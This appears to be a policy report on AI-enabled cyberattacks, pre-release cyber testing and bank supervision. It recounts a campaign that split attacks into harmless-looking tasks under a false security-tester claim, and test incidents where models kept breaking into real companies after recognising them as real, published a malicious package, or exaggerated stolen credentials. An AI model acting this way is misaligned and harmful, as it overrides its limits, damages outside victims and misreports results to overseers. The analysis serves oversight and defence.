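Cybersecurity companies are better placed than chip makers to learn about attacks, because customers pay them to watch the machines that attackers try to enter. A chip maker learns nothing about an attack from the processors used to carry it out. Some cybersecurity companies also test models before release, and some help customers recover from break-ins. These skills differ enough that a firm may be good at one and have no experience of the others.

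### Watching customers' machines

A security company installs a small program, called a sensor, on each of a customer's computers. The sensor records which programs start, which files change, who logs in and which outside addresses the computer contacts. It sends this data to the company's servers, where software compares it with known attacks and with the customer's normal activity. If something looks wrong, the sensor can stop a program or cut the computer off from the network.

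The company also sees many customers at once. Suppose an attacker picks 30 targets, and a security company protects one organisation in five. If the choice of targets has nothing to do with who protects them, the chance that at least two are its customers is:

1 − 0.8^30 − 30 × 0.2 × 0.8^29 ≈ 99%

When the same suspicious file turns up at two customers, a cybersecurity company's analysts can tell that it is part of a campaign. Each victim alone would see only one odd break-in. A government agency normally has no sensors on private companies' machines, so it learns of an attack on a bank when somebody reports it. A model developer has records of its own users' requests, but not of what happens on any machines those users attack.

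Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case, an operation against roughly thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to survey networks, find weaknesses, collect passwords and sort stolen data. Its members told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts, alerted victims and worked with the authorities. The group's false claim to work in security is a good reason for developers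 to verify anyone who asks for fewer restrictions on those grounds.

Anthropic knew from its own logs that the attackers were using AI, but it had to infer how much the model did unaided. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, because requests arrived at several per second and the model took in far more data than it wrote. Those patterns are good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but Anthropic does not explain how it turned them into a percentage. In its two worked examples, people spent between 2 and 20 minutes on tasks that took the model between one and six hours, so they contributed about 1% to 14% of the time. That is mostly below the 10–20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign, so either effort means something other than time or the estimate is rough.

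The victims' evidence would have been much less clear. GTG-1002 relied mainly on open-source tools that human attackers and legitimate security testers also use. A victim's sensors would have recorded scans, logins with stolen passwords and large database queries. Great speed suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, because ordinary scanning programs have been fast for decades.

| Trace | Who holds it | Evidence of AI use |
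|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model and its answers | Developer, or the cloud provider serving the model | Direct, if the company keeps the text |
| Rate and timing of requests | Developer or cloud provider | Good evidence that the model worked with little supervision |
| Scans, logins and commands on the target | Victim's security software | Weak, since people and scripts leave similar traces |
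| Malware containing prompts or a model's address | Victim's security software | Strong |

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware of that last kind, which sent requests to an open-weight model hosted online and ran the commands it got back. But GTG-1002's attackers kept the model on their own side, so their victims would probably have found no such malware.

The developer also needs the victim's telemetry. Claude often exaggerated its success to the attackers and reported having passwords that did not work, so a developer that relied on its own logs would overcount the break-ins. A developer also cannot see attacks that use another company's model. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has any logs, and investigators may have only the traces left on the victim's systems.

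Victims can miss an attack. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations by accident in 2026. The company had reached two of them by the end of July, and neither had noticed. But Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's models broke into, recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. These cases are useful because the developers' records prove that AI carried out the attacks. They suggest that some victims learn much more than others.

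Security software can also miss misbehaviour by the customer's own AI agent, a model that can use tools and act on its own. If hidden text in a document tricks the agent into sending out files, the sensor may record only permitted actions by an authorised account. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop wanted telemetry from inside the AI system for this reason.

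Misuse reports now cover many more groups. Anthropic published another report in September 2026, and Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, lists 37 of Anthropic's group labels under that report.

### How a simulated network test works

Developers hire outside companies to test models before release partly because, as Anthropic explains, these companies can offer a wider range of tests than Anthropic could build alone. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* distinguishes three kinds of cyber test. Question-and-answer tests mainly check what a model knows and what it refuses to do. Capture-the-flag challenges and network tests measure what it can attack. The AI Security Institute used both of these on Claude Mythos Preview.

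Engineers build a network test from a plausible attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which a malicious employee of a medium-sized company wants data from a production database. The engineers invent a company and build its network. They give the model a goal, the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target. The model must survey the network, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

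Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations within about 48 to 72 hours, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. Developers often switch off a model's safety filters for these tests to learn what it can do without them, which means the tests involve the model at its most dangerous.

A success shows that the model can carry out that attack on that network, but not that it would succeed against a network with active defenders. The AI Security Institute's simulations had the same limit. A failure is harder to interpret. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 straight failures, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.3%. But more attempts do not help if the test is faulty, for example because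 the model cannot reach the machine it is supposed to attack.

### When tests reached real companies

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the fullest account. All three incidents involved test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

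In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but continued.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos used credentials it stole there to get further into that company's systems. Early on, it had considered that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then convinced itself otherwise. The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized the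 company was real.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), and more disclosures followed.

| Developer and model | Made public | Real targets | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 30 July | One company | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 30 July | One security company, and other systems that ran the package | No, it decided that the internet was simulated |
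| Anthropic, research model | 30 July | One company | Yes |
| OpenAI, model not named | 4 August | One website | Not reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 August | One outside service | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini | September | Three companies | Yes, according to Google |

That makes at most eight organisations, not counting others that ran the package. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular reports that several models attacked the same website. Irregular has not published a total.

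Irregular did not run every test that went wrong in 2026. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment, as ComplexDiscovery points out, although Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* links it to Irregular. Another firm, Frontier Security, ran a test of the Kimi model that also led to an incident.

The AI Security Institute also had incidents in a test that began on 25 July, in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By comparison, neither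 Anthropic nor Irregular noticed Anthropic's earliest incidents, which dated from April, for about three months.

### Who was responsible

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, largely accepts this. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributed the breaches to human error and time pressure and said the fix was "actually very straightforward".

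Anthropic was more generous to Irregular, attributing the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It listed checks that either could have made and treated the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular bears most of the blame because it built the environment. But the developers let Irregular run models without their usual filters, and Anthropic could have found the problem much earlier, since it found it within a day of looking.

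Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and because a model in a hacking test always looks suspicious. The argument is fair for detecting incidents from the model's behaviour, but weak for detecting them from its network connections. If a machine is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to the internet is a warning, whatever the model is trying to do.

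*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) interprets the disclosures as mainly about managing a supplier, not about four developers losing control of their models. This is mostly right, but no network setting explains why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went too far, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. Irregular's claim that the problem came from a "single evaluation scenario" is harder to accept, because Anthropic describes three different scenarios.

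Irregular has since disabled the affected test, expanded human review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, in case somebody has registered a matching website. Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on vendors. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and stopping rules.

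### Recovering from a break-in

After a break-in, responders have to find every machine and account the attacker controls, preserve evidence, shut the attacker out and restore the systems. A model developer can close the attacker's account, but someone with access to the victim's machines has to find and remove whatever the attacker left there. In one GTG-1002 intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account so that the group could return, and Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed access to other teams. Government responders can help, but they would struggle to respond to break-ins at dozens of companies at once, and a security company often already has sensors in place.

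AI makes incident response harder. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may move faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

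To react quickly, security companies need deep access to customers' machines and a way to update them all at short notice. CrowdStrike showed the danger of this on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its sensor on Windows computers. One of the update's new instructions for recognising attacks required the sensor to check a 21st value when the program had supplied only 20, so the sensor tried to read memory outside the permitted area. An ordinary program would have closed, but the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where attackers cannot easily switch it off and where an error can stop the whole computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

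CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But large organisations are the typical customers for this kind of software, so the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand because the machines could not start up to download a fix. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take 2.1 million hours, or about 1,000 people working for a year.

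CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, lets customers decide how soon to take them, and checks for this type of error. Microsoft began requiring its security partners to release updates gradually, and in June 2025 it announced a preview of changes that would let security products run outside the kernel.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a mistake but delays protection for some customers by hours, and an attacker performing several operations per second can do a lot in that time. If a frontier model is about to make a new kind of attack easy, it makes sense to give security companies enough warning to prepare an update without rushing. They should also use early access to examine their own update systems, because someone who took over such a system could deliberately do more damage than CrowdStrike did when it accidentally crashed those machines.

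### What a review would require of these firms

The public does not know whether the unpublished US framework lets officials use commercial testers. If it does, officials should first make sure that the test environment is safe. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices, including allowing connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and planting decoys that reveal when an agent is somewhere it shouldn't be. (Federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence" in official communications.) Testers should also expect agents to find misconfigurations often, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

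The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break explicit or implicit limits. Anthropic's prompts never told Claude where it could not look, but since the definition includes implicit limits, a developer could not easily argue that a break-in doesn't count just because nobody had forbidden it.

The Australian government's 12 November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. In Irregular's tests, the prompt did nothing to contain the models and probably made matters worse, because models working on the assumption that they were offline treated real companies as fictional.

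A safe environment also needs qualified people with enough time to check it. The US review allows up to 30 days, at least ten times as long as Irregular's usual turnaround, so officials would have less excuse to skip those checks. Officials would also need people who can read long records of what a model did. NIST found that AI tools for reviewing these records work best when given concrete examples of what to look for, and it expects evaluators to keep inspecting records manually as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the executive order may increase demand for companies that check AI systems, which could make good reviewers hard to find.

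The 2026 record is worst on disclosure. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It had already told Google about the problem in late July. Google made sure the three companies learned of the break-ins but saw no need for a public statement, because the model had done no damage. The public found out in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported the story.

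Irregular waited for its clients' statements before giving its account. That account still gave no count of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it contained "a lot of marketing spin". It is understandable for a testing company to let clients speak first, since they pay it and trust it with unreleased models. But a reviewer who depends on its results cannot wait seven weeks to find out that the test was faulty.

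The October practices only partly solve this. They ask organisations to share details of control incidents with NIST and the NSA voluntarily, and with the public as early as feasible "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Google could have followed that advice and still decided that a public statement was not appropriate.

A contract could be stricter. SC Media's commentary proposes that customers be able to find out, months later, whether a faulty setup affected their tests, which requires the tester to record the configuration of every run. A government that relies on commercial tests should demand the same and make sure the tester can report a fault to it without first asking the developer for permission.

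## Why are banks involved?

Banks stand out among the businesses that cybersecurity companies protect because an attack on one bank can harm the customers of many others. The government also already supervises banks, so it can make them act on a warning, which it can't do with most companies.

### Old software and fast payments

Many large banks keep their accounts in programs that run on mainframe computers. The oldest parts of these programs date from the 1970s or 1980s, and the people who wrote them have probably retired. Banks have since connected the programs to cash machines, card networks and mobile apps, so an attacker who breaks into a newer system may find a route to the old one. Few attackers used to know how such software worked, which gave it some protection. An AI model that can analyse a compiled program without its source code weakens that protection.

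Changing the software is also risky. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system over a weekend. The data arrived intact, but the system malfunctioned, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The bank took until December to return to normal, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Banks have good reason to test changes slowly, but this leaves known flaws open for longer. An early warning therefore helps them more than it helps a company that can update its website in an afternoon.

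The larger danger is in payments. If an attack stops a big bank from sending money but not from receiving it, money builds up there and other banks run short of cash for their own payments. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) models this for the network that carries large transfers between American banks. It estimates that disabling any one of the five most active banks would significantly affect 38% of the network on average, and that the damage would grow if other banks hoarded cash out of caution. These estimates come from a simulation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could lend to banks that ran short, but a loan would not repair corrupted records of who owns what.

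Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that advanced models have made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to share this fear.

An outage could also damage confidence. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which had suffered real losses, withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. A bank with a broken computer system may be financially sound, but customers who can't see their balances have no easy way to know that.

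### How one flaw cut off nearly 300 banks

An attacker can disrupt many banks without breaking into any of them, as happened in India in 2024. That January, the developers of Jenkins, an open-source tool for building and releasing software, patched a flaw that let outsiders read files on a server. According to the security company CloudSEK, attackers later exploited the flaw on a server at Brontoo Technology Solutions. Brontoo worked with C-Edge Technologies, which ran banking systems for small banks across the country. The attackers used that connection to get ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) into C-Edge.

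On 31 July the operator of India's retail payment systems disconnected C-Edge to stop the attack from spreading. Customers of nearly 300 small banks lost access to those systems until C-Edge was back online the next day. Disconnecting the supplier was probably the right decision, but this defence itself caused much of the disruption. The banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payment volume, so the effect on the economy was very small.

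A supplier to larger banks could do far more damage, and just three companies, Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry, provide the core account systems of most US banks.

CloudSEK's account of the route is one company's reconstruction. If it is correct, a patch for the flaw had existed for six months before the attack, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped. The 300 banks needed another company, which most of them had probably never heard of, to install the patch.

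### What officials told bank chiefs about Mythos

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury. Two officials have confirmed the meeting on the record. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on Fox News that Bessent "went through the cyber risks" (Azhar, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, mentioned it in a speech on 27 April. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) calls such discussions "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system.

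Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, lists the guests as the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and adds that Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners Anthropic had named. The officials were therefore warning five banks about a model that, as far as the public knew, none of them could use.

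Bloomberg's sources described an urgent meeting called at short notice, while Hassett stressed that the bankers were in town anyway, and both accounts can be true. Hassett also claimed that Anthropic had agreed to delay public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had been talking to officials about the model, but it presented the restriction as its own precaution, so Hassett's remark is weak evidence that the government had any say over the timing.

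The Federal Reserve then spent at least three months without access to the model it had warned banks about, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted. In July it was unclear whether the Fed had gained access. A supervisor can pass on a warning without having the model, but it would struggle to judge a bank's claim to have fixed everything the model could find.

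Canada held a similar meeting that week. A finance ministry spokesperson told Reuters that the ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives had discussed cybersecurity, including Anthropic's model, on Friday 10 April. The British evidence is weaker, because Bloomberg only relayed a Telegraph report that the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives.

Since then, the Federal Reserve has repeated the warning in general terms. In June it testified to Congress that frontier models had "dramatically accelerated" the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in the banking system. In September, Bowman told a workshop for community banks that boards and managers should take an active part in preventing cyber incidents (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

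In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, had already listed cyber risk and reliance on a few suppliers among the ways AI could threaten financial stability. Bowman chairs one of the Board's committees, which has been preparing a report on sound practices for adopting AI. She expected a draft for comment in the third quarter of 2026. Judging by her description, the report is mainly about how financial firms can use AI well, though she also wanted regulators to consider making their cybersecurity expectations consistent across countries.

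### Why the Treasury has a leading part

*Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as giving the Treasury, along with the NSA, a central role in oversight.

The Treasury does have relevant experience. It is the federal government's lead agency for financial-sector security, and its bureaus include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the main bank supervisors. Bessent also chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where US financial regulators meet. The council held a roundtable on AI and cybersecurity on 27 April, five weeks before Trump signed the order. Bessent would know whom to call if a new model put payments at risk, as he showed three weeks before the roundtable.

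Mondaq relays the objection that AI and cybersecurity lie outside the Treasury's core expertise. This objection is weaker for testing models, because the NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. It is stronger for the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse, which handles flaws in software that hospitals and water companies also use. The Treasury doesn't have the working relationship with those sectors that it has with banks, and has to rely on CISA to reach them.

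Banks must be willing to tell the Treasury about their weaknesses, and its security record gives them a reason to hesitate, even though competent organisations suffer breaches too. In late November 2026 an intruder broke into part of the systems of its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and FinCEN took some of them offline. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, which contained sensitive information about banks, and JPMorganChase reportedly limited what it sent the agency electronically.

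The Treasury is a sensible choice for warning banks, but a much less sensible one for coordinating repairs across the whole economy. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties pressed Bessent about AI when he testified to a House committee in September.

### What bank supervisors can require

Supervisors already have compulsory powers over banks. Their examiners can read a bank's records, question its staff and test its controls. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that requires the bank to fix the problem. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of state-chartered banks, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federally insured credit unions, which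 are member-owned lenders.

Under a rule adopted in 2021, a bank must also notify its federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. A supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a disruption that lasts, or will probably last, at least four hours. The rule covers incidents that cause actual harm, so a bank that uses a model to find a flaw nobody has exploited would normally have nothing to report.

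The rules on AI itself are looser. For years, supervisors applied their guidance on "model risk" (the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation) to many kinds of software. On 17 April 2026, ten days after the meeting on Mythos, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it with narrower guidance that they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC bulletin leaves out generative AI (models that produce text or code) and AI agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman explained that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose. She may be right, but the timing was awkward because the newest systems had just alarmed her colleagues. Banks still had to manage the risk from generative AI and agents under their general duties.

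The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. It has 16 components under the headings purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains. For example, an examiner may look at which systems an AI agent can access, who can stop it, and whether the bank could reconstruct and reverse what it did.

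The OCC's framework ranks AI by the harm it could cause, not by how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example: a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC describes four tiers, from tools that people fully control to autonomous systems that could do customers serious financial harm.

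Coding assistants may belong in a higher tier if they can change live systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). A bank with early access to a frontier model could have it search a read-only copy of the bank's code for flaws. If the model can also install its own patches, examiners would have reason to ask much harder questions.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and Crowell & Moring add that departing from it is not by itself grounds for a formal finding. The framework is also a little confusing about risk appetite. In Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners should not require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the part on oversight suggests that boards may set one. More importantly, the framework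 covers only the AI that banks use themselves, so a bank could follow all of it and still be exposed to an attacker with a better model.

Other supervisory changes are still under way. Bowman called the guidance on managing suppliers "vague", and the agencies are rewriting it. Hill (2026) reports in *FDIC Eyes Potential Overhaul Of Bank IT Exam Practices* that the FDIC has begun reviewing how it examines banks for technology risk and wants to concentrate on financially significant threats. The Federal Reserve is also prioritizing problems that could make a bank fail. If examiners apply these priorities to each bank separately, they could miss a case like C-Edge. A one-day outage would not bankrupt any of the small banks, so no examiner would rank it highly, but the combined effect was large enough for the payment operator to intervene.

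### The hearing of 1 December

The heads of the OCC, FDIC and NCUA and the Federal Reserve's Bowman appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December, at a hearing the committee's Democrats list as *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*. Representative Pete Sessions, a Republican, asked whether government databases might be the next targets of cyberattacks, so most of the answers were about the agencies' own computers.

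FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* gives the fullest account. Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC, said the agency has new security and technology chiefs and is keeping a "critical eye" on its public websites. John Crews of the NCUA cited good results from security audits and a request for more money. Travis Hill of the FDIC told members his agency was "very focused" on the threat. Only Bowman said much about the banks, testifying that the Federal Reserve works closely with the sector to understand how firms use AI models to "identify and patch any vulnerabilities that exist".

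FedScoop reports no figures that would let an outsider check these reassurances, such as how many banks have used a frontier model on their own systems or how quickly they patch the flaws it finds. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, was sceptical and cited the FinCEN breach. She promised that "things will change here" when her party takes control of both chambers in January. Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026) calls her the frontrunner to chair the committee, though she has a challenger. It also predicts that Senator Elizabeth Warren will lead the Senate Banking Committee. As chair, either could ask the regulators for the figures on model use and patching.

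### Supervising the companies that banks depend on

When hundreds of banks share a supplier, examining the banks one at a time is a slow way to find a flaw in it. Europe and Britain have therefore created regimes for critical third parties, which are suppliers that financial regulators supervise directly because so many financial firms depend on them.

The European Union's version is part of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They first apply numerical tests, such as whether a supplier supports critical functions at firms holding at least 10% of the assets in their category. They then consider how important those firms are and how easily the firms could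 switch suppliers. A supplier has six weeks to object before the authorities decide.

The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and FIS. For each company, one of the three authorities leads the oversight, and its inspectors can demand documents, interview staff and visit data centres. If a supplier refuses, the authority can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's revenue, which a cloud provider would notice but could afford. Recommendations about a supplier's security are not directly binding, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of its services.

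In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier by regulation if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents and assess itself every year. Regulators can commission an expert review and restrict the company from serving financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

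US bank regulators have an older and simpler power. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine certain services that suppliers perform for banks, much as if the bank performed them itself. The OCC (2026) describes these examinations in its cybersecurity report and says it often coordinates them with other agencies. Congress let the NCUA's equivalent power over credit unions' suppliers expire at the end of 2001. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on one cloud supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions.

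| | How a supplier comes under supervision | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Three authorities designate it, using registers of contracts | Make financial firms stop using it |
| United Kingdom | The Treasury designates it by regulation | Restrict it from serving financial firms |
| United States | It performs a covered service for a bank | Examine the service and order corrections |

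AI developers could fall under all three. DORA covers digital services that a company supplies continuously, which fits a model that banks use over the internet. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore qualify if enough firms relied on one of them for critical functions. Neither was on the first list, which included Google and Microsoft as cloud providers. A bank that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock may have its main contract with Amazon, which makes the developer's importance harder to see in the registers.

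But designation would add little to a review of cyber capabilities. These regimes are meant to ensure that banks can keep operating if a supplier fails. Inspectors could ask a developer about outages, access controls and stolen data, but they would have no obvious reason to test whether its model can break into a bank. Attackers may also use a model from a company that has no bank customers.

### Large banks with early access, small banks with vendors

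The OCC supervises 961 banks, of which 695 have less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 have more than $10 billion. A large bank with early access, such as JPMorganChase, has security staff who can run the model, check its findings and repair the bank's own code. A community bank typically rents its account system, website and mobile app from vendors and may have only a few people managing all its technology.

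Bowman acknowledged in April that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos and that smaller ones may have fewer resources. But access alone would do little for a community bank, because under terms like OpenAI's it would need its vendor's consent to examine the software it depends on most. If the bank found a flaw, it would have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

Giving the model to the vendor would be more useful. A vendor that runs one shared system for 500 banks can protect them all with a single repair. If each bank runs its own copy, all 500 have to install the patch, and the least attentive will take months. Examiners could then check whether the vendor had searched its code for flaws and how fast its customers had updated, which would be a better use of their time than asking 500 small banks about a model that none of them has.

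## How would news of a flaw or an incident reach those who must act?

A vendor can protect 500 banks with one repair, but someone has to tell it about the flaw first. News of an attack can be harder to pass on, because the victim, the model's developer and the next target may have no contact with one another. US law leaves most of this reporting to voluntary channels, and the government has published little about the newest one, Gold Eagle.

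### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a large bank gets early access to a frontier model and uses it to search its payment software for flaws. The model flags one in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Two volunteers maintain the library, and thousands of organisations use it, including the big cloud providers.

The bank's security team first has to reproduce the flaw, for example by building a file that crashes the library. It then writes a report with the affected versions, the test file and perhaps a suggested patch. It can send the report to the maintainers, to Gold Eagle or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports for decades.

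Whoever receives the report confirms the flaw and checks whether it is new. Two organisations that use the same model may well find the same flaw, but their reports can look different if the affected library crashes in a different place each time. To remove duplicates, an analyst has to compare the causes of the crashes.

The maintainers then write a patch and test that it doesn't break other programs. They may warn a few large users privately so they can prepare. After the release, every company that has built the library into a product has to issue its own update, and customers have to install it. A cloud provider can patch its own services centrally, but on rented machines the customer usually has to install the patch.

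| Stage | Likely cause of delay | Who could leak the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Legal review at the bank | Bank staff, or the model's developer if it keeps requests |
| Validation and removal of duplicates | Too few analysts | The coordinator |
| Patch | Volunteers' limited time | Maintainers, or anyone who notices the code change |
| Private warning | Agreeing on a release date | Every organisation warned |
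| Distribution | Vendors who don't know their product contains the library | The patch itself reveals the flaw |
| Installation | Testing and restarts | The patch itself reveals the flaw |

The more organisations are warned privately about a flaw, the more likely it is to leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the release, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and almost 40% (1 − 0.99^50) with 50. Maintainers therefore have good reason to warn only a few, even though this leaves other banks uninformed for longer.

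A flaw is no longer secret once its patch is released, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the cloud provider Alibaba Cloud privately told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a widely used logging library, about a flaw later called Log4Shell. The flaw became public on 9 December. Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December, so someone else had known of the flaw before it was made public. The first fix was incomplete, and the maintainers had to release more. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as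 well. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### What Gold Eagle is meant to do

Section 2(d) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning so that teams don't duplicate each other's work, find and validate vulnerabilities, decide which to patch first, and help distribute the patches.

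The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, in mid-July. At launch, the White House (2026) claimed that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities from several industries, but it gave no number of reports, patches or participating companies. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

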